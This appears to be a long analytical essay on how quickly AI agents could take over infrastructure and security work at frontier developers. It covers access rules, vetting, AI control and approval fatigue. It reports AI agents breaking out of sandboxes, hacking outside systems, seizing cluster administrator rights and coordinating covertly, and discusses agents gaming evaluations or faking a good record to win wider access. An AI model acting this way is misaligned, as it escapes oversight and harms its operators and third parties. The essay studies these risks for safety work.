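In the fast cases, the software was good, but it also chose from a narrow set of actions, such as restarting a port or changing a fan's speed. It was usually clear within minutes whether an action had worked, and people could easily undo it. FBAR also ran the same code every time, so an engineer could read the code to see what it would do, whereas an AI agent may respond differently to two identical alerts.

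Some security work is also narrow and easy to reverse, such as removing a suspicious message or suspending an account for an hour. Agents could take over this work about as quickly as FBAR took over handling broken servers. But a wrongly dismissed alert may go unnoticed for months, and a company can't undo the theft of its model weights.

Serious attacks are rare as well. A developer that faces four a year would need 75 years to see an agent handle 300 of them. It could stage practice attacks to gather evidence faster, and probably should, but real attackers will try things that the practice attacks didn't include.

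An AI agent that uses an engineer's tools can start work immediately because it also gets the engineer's permissions, but such broad access is a security risk. Google's early scripts logged in to machines much as an engineer would, so whoever ran them needed root access to many machines. As Google grew more worried about attackers, it replaced those logins with services that carried out only specific actions and recorded every request. A developer that wants to give an agent narrower permissions has to build the right tools first, much as AT&T had to redesign its directories, although writing software is a lot quicker.

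Returning to manual operation can also get harder over time. Google shares Palcuie's worry that engineers will lose practice, and adds that the manual procedure may eventually disappear. A developer might then be able to switch its agents off but have nobody ready to take over.

### The failures nobody wrote up

All the fast cases come from companies describing their own successes. Facebook's article on FBAR, for example, ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Companies have much less reason to publish anything about a repair system they abandoned after a year. The table would also leave out an abandoned project, because it has no duration to record if it never reached the point where most of the work runs without approval.

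Counting only finished projects can make automation look much faster than it is. Suppose ten companies each try to automate a task. Three succeed in two years, three take 15 years, and four give up. Someone who looks at the finished projects after five years will see only the three that took two years and miss the other seven, which take 15 years or never succeed.

The AT&T case is biased in the opposite direction. Feigenbaum and Gross chose it as a "cautionary tale" because automation took so long, and the company's extensive archives let them document its failed trials.

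## Whether access rules and personnel vetting hold agents back

Companies and governments had rules about who may use sensitive systems long before they had AI agents. If developers applied all of these rules to agents, handing over security work could take many years, because an agent has no past to investigate. But only some of the rules depend on a person's character. The rules that limit permissions carry over to agents fairly easily, and the newest official guidance relies on them. That guidance is mostly voluntary, though, and an engineer can defeat much of it by letting an agent use their own login.

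### How people get sensitive access

Suppose a developer hires an engineer to help run its training clusters. Before she starts, the company checks her identity, work history and any criminal record. It then gives her access only to the clusters she works on, a rule called need-to-know. When she has to change a cluster's network settings, she requests administrator rights that expire after a few hours. Under another rule, separation of duties, somebody else administers the logs so that she can't erase the record of what she did. A second engineer must approve the most dangerous commands before they run.

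The standard US catalog of such rules is SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It includes controls for screening staff, separating duties, limiting privileges and requiring two people to authorize an action. Federal agencies have to apply the catalog to most of their systems, but private companies usually don't have to use it unless a contract requires it.

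SP 800-53 applies least privilege to both users and programs acting for them, but its screening provisions cover only individuals. A developer that followed it closely would have to limit what an agent can do, but would have no instructions for vetting it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs, level 3 as protection against cybercrime groups and insiders, and level 5 as protection against a nation state that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker guessed that most frontier developers were around levels 2 and 3. No developer publishes its level, and the guess may be out of date.

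Nevo and colleagues recommend reducing the number of people who can access the weights and starting a program to detect insider threats, both among their first steps. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies a similar scale of security levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Its first two levels mostly extend ordinary corporate practice. The third adds formal classification, separate compartments of knowledge and controls on insider risk. Intensive staff vetting appears only at the fourth and fifth levels, where developers might also need isolated facilities. RAND calls the scale descriptive, so it isn't a recommendation about which level developers should reach.

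If the speaker's guess is roughly right, most frontier developers haven't reached the levels at which even human staff face demanding vetting. A developer that checks its engineers only lightly is unlikely to restrict its agents because they haven't passed a background check.

### Security clearances

US government security clearances involve much more thorough vetting. An applicant needs a sponsor, such as an agency or a government contractor, and normally has to be an American citizen. Applicants report their past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check this information and, for a top-secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then judge the case against 13 guidelines on matters such as loyalty to the United States, foreign influence, money problems and past handling of protected information. The government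 keeps checking for new problems after it grants a clearance, and clearance holders still need a work-related reason to see any particular secret.

Waiting times for security clearances vary from year to year. In late 2024 an initial top-secret clearance took roughly eight months on average, although some people could start sooner on an interim clearance. In eight months, a developer that released four new models a year would replace its best agent two or three times.

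AI developers can't grant government clearances, but they could copy parts of the process. A standard proposed for RAND's level 5, which *security architecture* describes, would sort staff into five tiers by their access to sensitive models and infrastructure. People in the lowest tier would get basic checks. For the top two tiers, the company would interview employees and their references, and monitor the employees more closely. The proposal calls this the strongest feasible approximation of government clearances in the private sector.

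### Vetting something without a past

Clearance investigators use a person's past to predict how they will behave, and look for debts or relationships that a foreign government could exploit. A cleared person who leaks secrets can lose their career and go to prison. None of this applies directly to an AI agent, which has no debts, relatives or career.

An agent has no family to threaten, but attackers can still exploit it in other ways, for example by hiding instructions in a log file that it has to read. Agents may also have a partial equivalent to the fear of punishment. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 decides against escaping because it expects to gain more by appearing loyal, so the risk of detection influences it even though it can't be sent to prison. But this deterrent works only on an AI that plans ahead and believes somebody would catch it.

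A developer can, however, test an agent far more thoroughly than anyone could test an employee. It can stage the same temptation 10,000 times, with small variations, and examine everything the agent does. If the agent never misbehaves in these tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 3 in 10,000 such situations. An agent within that limit could still misbehave about twice a week if it met 1,000 similar situations a day.

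The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security agencies from five countries warn that agents may change their behavior during evaluation. A spy can also lie in an interview, but the investigator can check the answers against decades of records that the spy didn't write.

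Developers already do something similar to vetting. Anthropic's February risk report relies on "alignment audits", which look for signs that a model has dangerous goals. The report gives three reasons a model might do serious harm at work: it pursues such goals consistently, it pursues them only in some situations, or it makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high. Repeated testing should be good at finding frequent mistakes, but it is much worse at finding a goal that the model hides or acts on only in rare situations.

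Anthropic is confident in its audit partly because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. That argument was reasonable in February, but it gets weaker as models improve. Untrusted agents could therefore become harder to vet as they become more useful. Anthropic says it hopes to strengthen its assessments as models become more capable of subverting them.

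Once a developer has tested a model, it can start thousands of copies the same day, whereas it would have to investigate each new engineer separately. But the copies all share any flaw the tests missed. The tests also don't cover every way of using the model, because new instructions or tools can change what it does. On Anthropic's sensitive cluster, for example, old instructions caused new agents to run without asking for permission.

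### Which rules carry over

Permission rules are easier to apply to agents than personnel vetting, because they limit the damage without requiring anyone to know the agent's goals. The right-hand column of this table is an interpretation.

| Rule | What it does with people | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Background check | Uses the past to predict misconduct | Has no direct equivalent, though testing replaces part of it |
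| Need-to-know | Limits what one person can leak | Carries over, but an agent investigating faults has to read widely |
| Time-limited access | Makes a stolen login useful for less time | Carries over very well |
| Separation of duties | Forces a wrongdoer to find an accomplice | Weak if the agents are copies of one model |
| Co-approval | Adds a second judgment | Weak between copies, stronger with a person |

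Time-limited access may suit agents better than people, since an agent doesn't get tired of asking for permission. Separation of duties is harder to apply to agents. An engineer who wants to steal model weights takes a big risk when she asks a colleague to help, because the colleague may report her. An agent with hostile goals might not have to persuade a copy of itself, because the copy could already share those goals.

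Copies can also fail together without any hostile goals. Suppose people or agents submit 1,000 harmful requests over a year, and one reviewer catches 95 percent of them, so 50 get through. If a second reviewer is equally good and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only two or three get past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy that misses 80 percent of what the first one missed, 40 get through, so requiring a second approval adds little protection.

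A much cruder check can help more than the second copy. Conventional software that catches only half of harmful requests, but makes different mistakes from the model, would reduce the 50 to 25. Google's gateway, Actus, is partly such a check, because it tests whether nearby locations have enough spare capacity without relying on the agent's assessment.

A developer could also use a different company's model as the second reviewer, although it may not want a rival's product reading its most sensitive code. Its own older models avoid this problem but are weaker, like the Agent-3 copies that monitor Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say whether Google's isolated coding and reviewing agents must run on different models. Isolation stops the agents from influencing each other, but it can't remove a bias they already share.

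### What governments recommend

Six agencies wrote the joint guidance on agents: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. The guidance's most restrictive advice is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk, nonsensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. A frontier developer that took this literally couldn't let agents administer its training clusters or handle serious intrusions.

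The rest of the guidance is more permissive. The agencies explain how agents should get credentials for privileged actions and when people should approve high-impact ones, which would be unnecessary if agents did only harmless work. They suggest increasing autonomy in phases and reducing it after failures. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that organizations should start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's privileges. This phased approach is close to what Google already does, so it would delay L3 autonomy for the riskiest actions but not necessarily for routine repairs.

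The guidance includes an example of what the agencies want to prevent. A company gives the agent that installs its security updates permission to change files on every device. An insider asks the agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so the agent deletes the evidence. Engineers call an agent misused in this way a "confused deputy".

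Several of the recommended controls would have stopped this. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should have no permission to change logs, and that a person should review every request to delete them. Agents must also not change their own privileges, and people should decide in advance which actions need human approval. The agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and to prove, before privileged actions, that it is running the expected code. That check would help if someone had replaced the agent's software, but it can't detect bad intentions in the original model.

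The agencies recommend that several agents approve any action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve high-stakes actions. The guidance doesn't require the agents to run on different models. If they all ran on the same one, their approvals of moderate-stakes actions could be much weaker than they look.

NIST is working on the more basic question of how to identify an agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project to demonstrate how existing standards for logins and permissions could work for agents. Their possible test cases include agents that respond to security threats and agents that help deploy software. They don't yet have answers to some of the hardest questions, such as how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and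 how to link an agent's identity to the person who approved its work.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of them but is still collecting comments, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI"). The center plans to publish a practical guide eventually.

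NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its existing catalog of controls to particular uses. It has proposed one for single agents and another for multi-agent systems, and its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists one for AI developers. The overlays could matter more than the guide because agencies and auditors already know how to check compliance with the catalog.

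| Rules | Do they bind a frontier developer? |
|---|---|
| NIST's SP 800-53 | Only through a contract or the developer's own choice |
| Joint guidance on agents | No |
| NIST's agent identity project | No, and it is unfinished |
| RAND's security levels | No |
| Google's rules for agents | Only Google, which can change them |

Google's rules are the strictest of these in practice, because its software enforces some of them. They require a complete, unalterable record of everything an agent does and reserve some actions for people. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't list the reserved actions, so outsiders can't tell whether changing access rules is one of them.

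### When an agent borrows a login

An engineer who wants an agent to work immediately can let it use her account. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that giving agents personal or work credentials has quickly become common. Many people also run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, which lets an agent impersonate them and do anything they can do.

Google can reserve an action for people only if its systems can tell people and agents apart. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the system can't distinguish it from her, so it lets the agent proceed and records the action under her name. An investigator can't tell from the log whether she did it, told an agent to do it, or didn't know it had happened.

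Co-approval can fail in the same way. If one engineer's agent requests a risky change under her login and another engineer's agent approves it under his, the log shows two people agreeing, even though neither looked at the change. Both agents may also be copies of one model. The company is then at L3 in practice, although its policy of two human approvers puts it at L2.

A company might not notice for a long time that employees have lent their accounts to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and blocking any that aren't on it. But this check catches an unregistered agent only if it has its own identity. If 5 percent of a company's 1,000 engineers each lent their account to an agent, 50 agents would have an employee's access and the register could still appear complete.

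Some AI agents work with an engineer's permissions, which has already contributed to problems. Amazon's Kiro deleted an environment while working for an engineer whose permissions were broader than expected. Anthropic's feature-release agent also runs with the permissions of the engineer who built it. These two cases don't show how common the practice is at frontier developers. Fisher and Galluzzo, who drew on public comments and discussions with people involved in AI agents, don't give a percentage either.

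An agent can also pick up credentials that nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that organizations often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent looking for a way to finish its task might find and use them. Many of these keys work for anyone who holds them and stay valid for a long time. Time-limited access would reduce this problem, but only if the company also found and cancelled its old keys.

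Asking people to approve everything isn't a good solution either, because they pay less attention as the requests pile up. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to an attack in which a thief who has someone's password sends login requests to that person's phone until they tap "approve" to make the requests stop.

They recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, and running local agents inside a sandbox. They add that in consumer products, the secure way will also have to be the easy way. One reader commented that engineers at companies take these shortcuts because they are the fastest way to get an agent working. The reader works for a company with its own identity product, but the explanation fits the Anthropic and Amazon cases well. A frontier developer could fix much of this by building a tool that issues an agent's identity in seconds. Until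 it does, its access rules may mostly slow down the engineers who follow them.

### What governments could require

Governments could turn some of these recommendations into law, as they have in other dangerous fields. American laboratory staff, for example, must pass an FBI check before they get access to the most dangerous pathogens. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) studied how such industries control internal access and proposed similar limits for advanced AI that developers use internally, based on what a person needs and potentially on a security clearance. They also examined more than 20 existing and proposed legal texts and found that most could be interpreted as covering AI used only internally. That gives regulators a possible starting point, but it doesn't mean the texts already require vetting.

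In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program to develop the highest level of protection, including personnel security. The program would give the government and industry the option of securing AI systems at that level, but it wouldn't by itself force developers to do so.

Enacted rules are milder. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them choose the methods. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Much like NIST's catalog, it covers both people and models, asking for background checks on people who could access unreleased weights and for measures such as sandboxes that prevent models from copying themselves out. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a convenient way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

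A law that required clearances for everyone who administers a frontier cluster might not restrict agents. Governments clear people but approve software by assessing the system it runs on. If lawmakers followed that practice, an agent could start work as soon as somebody approved the system, while a new engineer waited months for a clearance. To slow the handover, lawmakers would have to specify which actions only a cleared person may take or approve.

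### How vetting people could speed the handover

Suppose a developer has 100 infrastructure engineers when the government starts requiring clearances, and 30 of them can't get one, many because they aren't citizens. If the amount of work doubles over the following year, the remaining 70 engineers can do 35 percent of it, and agents have to do the other 65 percent. Without the rule, the 100 engineers could have done half. Vetting would therefore push the company to hand more work to agents, although in this example the growth in work matters considerably more than the lost engineers.

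OpenBrain's loss of staff without clearances in *AI 2027* is an example of this effect. Strict security could have the same effect even if enough people were eligible. Many engineers would dislike working in an isolated facility under close monitoring, so the developer might have to pay them much more, an expense it would avoid by using agents.

The shortage would also affect approvals. If only cleared engineers may approve risky actions, the 70 who remain would have to review requests from a growing number of agents. The company could hire and clear more people, which takes months, or let the agents wait. It might instead decide that more actions are routine enough to run without approval. This is the quickest option, and a law that requires engineers to be vetted but doesn't specify which decisions they must make would allow it.

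## Whether security teams would accept agents they do not trust

Even careful vetting can't prove that an AI agent has good intentions. A security team could still give the agent access if the team believed its safeguards would stop a harmful action in time, and OpenAI and Anthropic already reason this way to some extent. This reasoning works much better for agents that make mistakes than for agents that may want to do harm. It also depends on the company being able to manage without the agent if it has to switch it off.

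### Mistakes and bad intentions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, trying to help but going further than the user would approve, perhaps by using a credential it found. It may make an honest error, such as mistaking a shared server for a test machine. An attacker may have hijacked it with hidden instructions. Or it may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said it did not currently see this in practice.

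In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic's defense in all four cases is to block the action. A safeguard can stop an agent from deleting a stranger's job without establishing why the agent tried. Official US guidance doesn't depend on motive either. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling "control incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A control incident is one in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take and that compromises its operator's controls, which can include both honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage.

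An agent's motive matters a lot, though, when a team decides how much access to give it. Suppose an agent has made 300 repairs without a serious error. If it would only ever cause harm by mistake, that record is good evidence about the next repair, and Google relies on such records when it promotes agents. But an agent with a hostile goal might make 300 good repairs to get wider permissions. Its record would look the same, so the security team also has to consider the most damage the agent could do on purpose.

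### Oversight as a substitute for trust

Researchers call this approach AI control. The developer assumes that alignment research may have failed and looks for safeguards that would let people stop even a hostile model before it did serious harm.

Suppose a company suspends a model the first time a monitor catches it attempting a harmful action. If the monitor catches 90 percent of attempts, a hostile model would complete an average of about 0.11 harmful actions before being suspended. If the monitor catches only 10 percent, the model would complete an average of nine. If the company keeps using the model after catching it, even the 90 percent monitor would let through one attempt in ten for as long as the model keeps trying.

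Even one successful attack by an untrusted agent would be too many if it led to the theft of the company's model weights. METR and the developers themselves have found that monitors can fail, so controlling these agents also requires limiting the damage they could do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it confines models to sandboxes and virtual machines on clusters that are cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models constantly test these barriers by trying to break out. But OpenAI also says that alignment becomes more important as models get broader access. An agent that runs clusters needs broad access, so confinement alone is a weaker reason to accept it.

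### Why a security team might say yes

A company that hires a contractor to maintain its network for a month doesn't know whether he is honest. Even if nobody suspects him of anything, it gives him an account that can change only certain systems, records what he does and has an employee review his work. Under the October practices, agents would work under similar controls, with access to only what they need and a monitored gateway for any network connections. The agencies wrote these for training and evaluation, but most of the practices would also suit operations.

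OpenAI has gone further and accepted a model it had caught misbehaving. It withdrew an unreleased model that had taken misaligned actions while employees were using it, then built a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to check what the model is doing. When OpenAI replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI put the model back to work. This is good evidence that a developer will give an untrusted model access if it can oversee the model, although it doesn't show that OpenAI would let such a model administer a cluster.

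Security teams at other companies seem to object most strongly when they can't control or observe an agent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose colleagues hated approving every action. His company considered it too dangerous, for both security and legal reasons, to let agents skip approval. He built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person, and dropped it when Anthropic released an automated check.

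When Anthropic put its Cowork agent inside a sealed virtual machine, corporate security teams complained that their software couldn't monitor what happened inside. Anthropic now lets them collect logs afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring. Isolating an agent can therefore make it safer and still lead a security team to withhold approval.

### When the suspect does most of the work

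The comparison with the contractor gets weaker once somebody suspects him, because the company can cancel his account that afternoon and lose little. If it suspends one of 100 engineers, the others each have about 1 percent more work.

Suppose agents running on one model make 60 of a company's 100 monthly repairs. Suspending the model would raise the engineers' workload from 40 repairs to 100, two and a half times as much. If the company had an older model that could handle 40 repairs, the engineers would have only 60. Keeping an older model ready is therefore an inexpensive way to make suspension practical, at least if the older model doesn't share the suspected flaw.

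OpenAI expects models to soon take over work that includes defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A company that suspended its main model could therefore lose many of its security agents just when it suspected an attack from inside.

Evidence of bad intentions is also likely to be ambiguous. When an agent uses a credential it shouldn't have, a company that depends on the agent has a strong incentive to call it overeager. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, argues that a developer should record a misalignment incident whenever a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard prevents it. That rule would at least stop a company from treating a blocked attempt as proof that nothing is wrong.

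OpenAI withdrew its misbehaving model, and Mowshowitz quotes an employee who said the company gave up some "internal acceleration" to do so. But OpenAI could still work without the model. A company whose clusters depended on a suspect model would lose much more by withdrawing it.

### The cost of asking a person

A security team could avoid much of this problem by having people approve every action, if those people read what they were approving. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026 they approved 97 percent, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

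Anthropic commissioned a more direct test of whether people read what they approve. The experiment had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

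Using both would have caught 89.6 percent. Human approval added almost nothing to the automated check, because the testers rejected only six commands that the check allowed. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and an engineer running a live cluster would probably be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had already concluded from the 93 percent figure that approval prompts weren't a meaningful control.

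People pay more attention when asked about larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. An engineer who approves one plan for a repair may therefore protect a cluster better than one who approves each of the repair's 50 commands.

Besides putting agents in sandboxes, Anthropic replaced constant requests for approval with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews risky actions. The agent can read files and edit code within a project without review. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop or ask a person.

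Auto mode saves a lot of time. At ten seconds per prompt, a person would need almost three hours to approve 1,000 actions. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked four in every 1,000 harmless actions, and the agent usually only had to try again.

Auto mode still restricts the actions that matter most in operations. Its default rules block agents from releasing code to production, disabling logs or changing their own permissions. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

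Anthropic uses auto mode by default for its own staff, and describes two cases involving operations in which auto mode blocked Claude's actions. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the other, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The billing case suggests that Claude already makes some access changes at Anthropic when employees ask for them.

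OpenAI's automated monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it covers, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. The whole process could take an hour, soon enough to interrupt the two-hour theft in *AI 2027* about halfway through. In a real case in September, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

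### What a safety case for operations would have to show

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It says these documents would ideally be as good as the "safety cases" used in other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls the safety-case standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

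Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that these managers would also be held accountable for incidents through their performance reviews, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The proposal covers only training, so it doesn't apply to a model that OpenAI's staff use to run a cluster.

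By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use. Such a review could include a safety case for operations, which would have to show that somebody else could finish a repair if the company paused the agent halfway through. A company can usually pause a training run without harming anyone, but pausing a repair may prolong an outage. A half-hour pause would use up most of the 43 minutes of monthly downtime that a 99.9 percent target allows.

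The table suggests what else a security team might ask for.

| What the case must show | Evidence for an agent that errs | Further evidence if it may intend harm |
|---|---|---|
| Its worst action is tolerable | Dry runs and limits on each action | Tests in which strong models try to exceed the limits |
| People find out in time | Response times in past incidents | Staged attacks, and logs the agent can't change |
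| Its repairs are reliable | A long record for each type of repair | None, because a hostile agent could build the same record |
| The company can work without it | Drills in which engineers take over | Drills that also remove it from security work |

Outsiders could check some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November, in which METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A security team might find their opinion more persuasive than that of managers who want to use the model.

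### How oversight could speed up the handover

Oversight slows each action an agent takes, but it can lead a security team to allow agents to act sooner. Suppose engineers take an hour per repair, an unsupervised agent takes 10 minutes, and checks add another five. At 100 repairs a month, the checks add 100 hours a year. If the security team accepts the agent a year earlier because of the checks, the company saves 900 hours in that year. It would take nine years of checks to offset that saving.

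OpenAI describes a similar tradeoff, saying that its new requirements slow model releases but give it more confidence to proceed. Anthropic also points out that a company can supervise an agent less closely when the agent is confined to a tight perimeter, and it offers a sandbox designed to let Claude Code run unattended.

The calculation assumes that the security team would otherwise have refused. If managers would have let the agent work without checks, adding checks only slows it down. This is realistic, because Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode partly because tired engineers were moving toward bypassing the checks. In that case, oversight probably made agents safer without leading to much earlier use.

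If a frontier developer's security team has a real veto, good oversight is much more likely to speed up the handover of routine repairs to agents than to persuade the team to let agents control permissions. An agent that can change access rules or logs can weaken the safeguards that made it acceptable to the team.

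## How security incidents in 2026 changed the pace

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training and testing, in most cases for weeks, and restricted what their agents could reach. They also gave AI more of the work of monitoring and investigating agents and looking for weaknesses, so the incidents slowed one part of the handover and sped up another.

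### What went wrong

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, agents taking a very difficult hacking test used the same server to reach the internet and share what they found. They broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had full administrator access to a research cluster.

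An internal team had seen some of this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled the next incident, a server outage on July 4, didn't know how much the behavior mattered. The agents' activity had overloaded the server. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. The alert that exposed the agents came on July 19, about seven weeks after the internal team first saw the behavior.

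IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). The account of the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude, and in September it disclosed a fourth. Anthropic says all four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Google and Meta also reported break-ins during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest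 AI model*.

On September 20, a model OpenAI was training found a way out of the "offline world", a stored copy of the web that OpenAI had built so models could practice browsing without accessing real sites. OpenAI was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites.

Most of these incidents arose in tests or training, unlike the accidents in which Amazon's Kiro and an agent at Anthropic deleted things during ordinary work. The test and training incidents are a poor guide to how an operations agent behaves on a normal day. The July tests left out safeguards that OpenAI's products have. Agents in those tests improvised a message board on OpenAI's server, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI later found that giving agents ChatGPT's usual instructions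 and software could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

But the July incident is relevant to Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, which implied that withholding administrator rights would protect a company for only a limited time against an AI that was good enough at hacking. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents became administrators of a real cluster although nobody had given them that job. They didn't keep the cluster for long, because OpenAI began shutting down the tests the same day.

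### What stopped, and for how long

Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then decided case by case which workloads could restart. It also quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the attack.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to the incident and partly to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking ability.

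The September escape led to another pause. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. In a later statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI tied the pause to the escape instead. Training resumed after 11 days, on October 1.

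On September 28, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns. In November, it cited the model as one it had held back to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models, including tests run by outside partners. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks used to train models) for several weeks. By August 31, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review or a better monitor.

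| Developer | What it stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Summer, announced August 18 | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer | Still on hold on August 26 |
| OpenAI | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | September 20 | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | No announced end |
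| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments | After the July incidents | Several weeks, longer for some |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's two training pauses with known lengths total 25 days, about a fifth of the time between July 21, when it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the end of November. However, the pauses covered different work.

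Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported this alongside the pauses, but Anthropic says the effort began in early April, months before it discovered the break-ins. Most teams had met their security targets by early summer. The move is therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic responds to an incident, but it shows how the spread of agents affected the company. Anthropic gave three reasons for the move: Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, new infrastructure was appearing quickly, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that its older access controls and monitoring couldn't handle.

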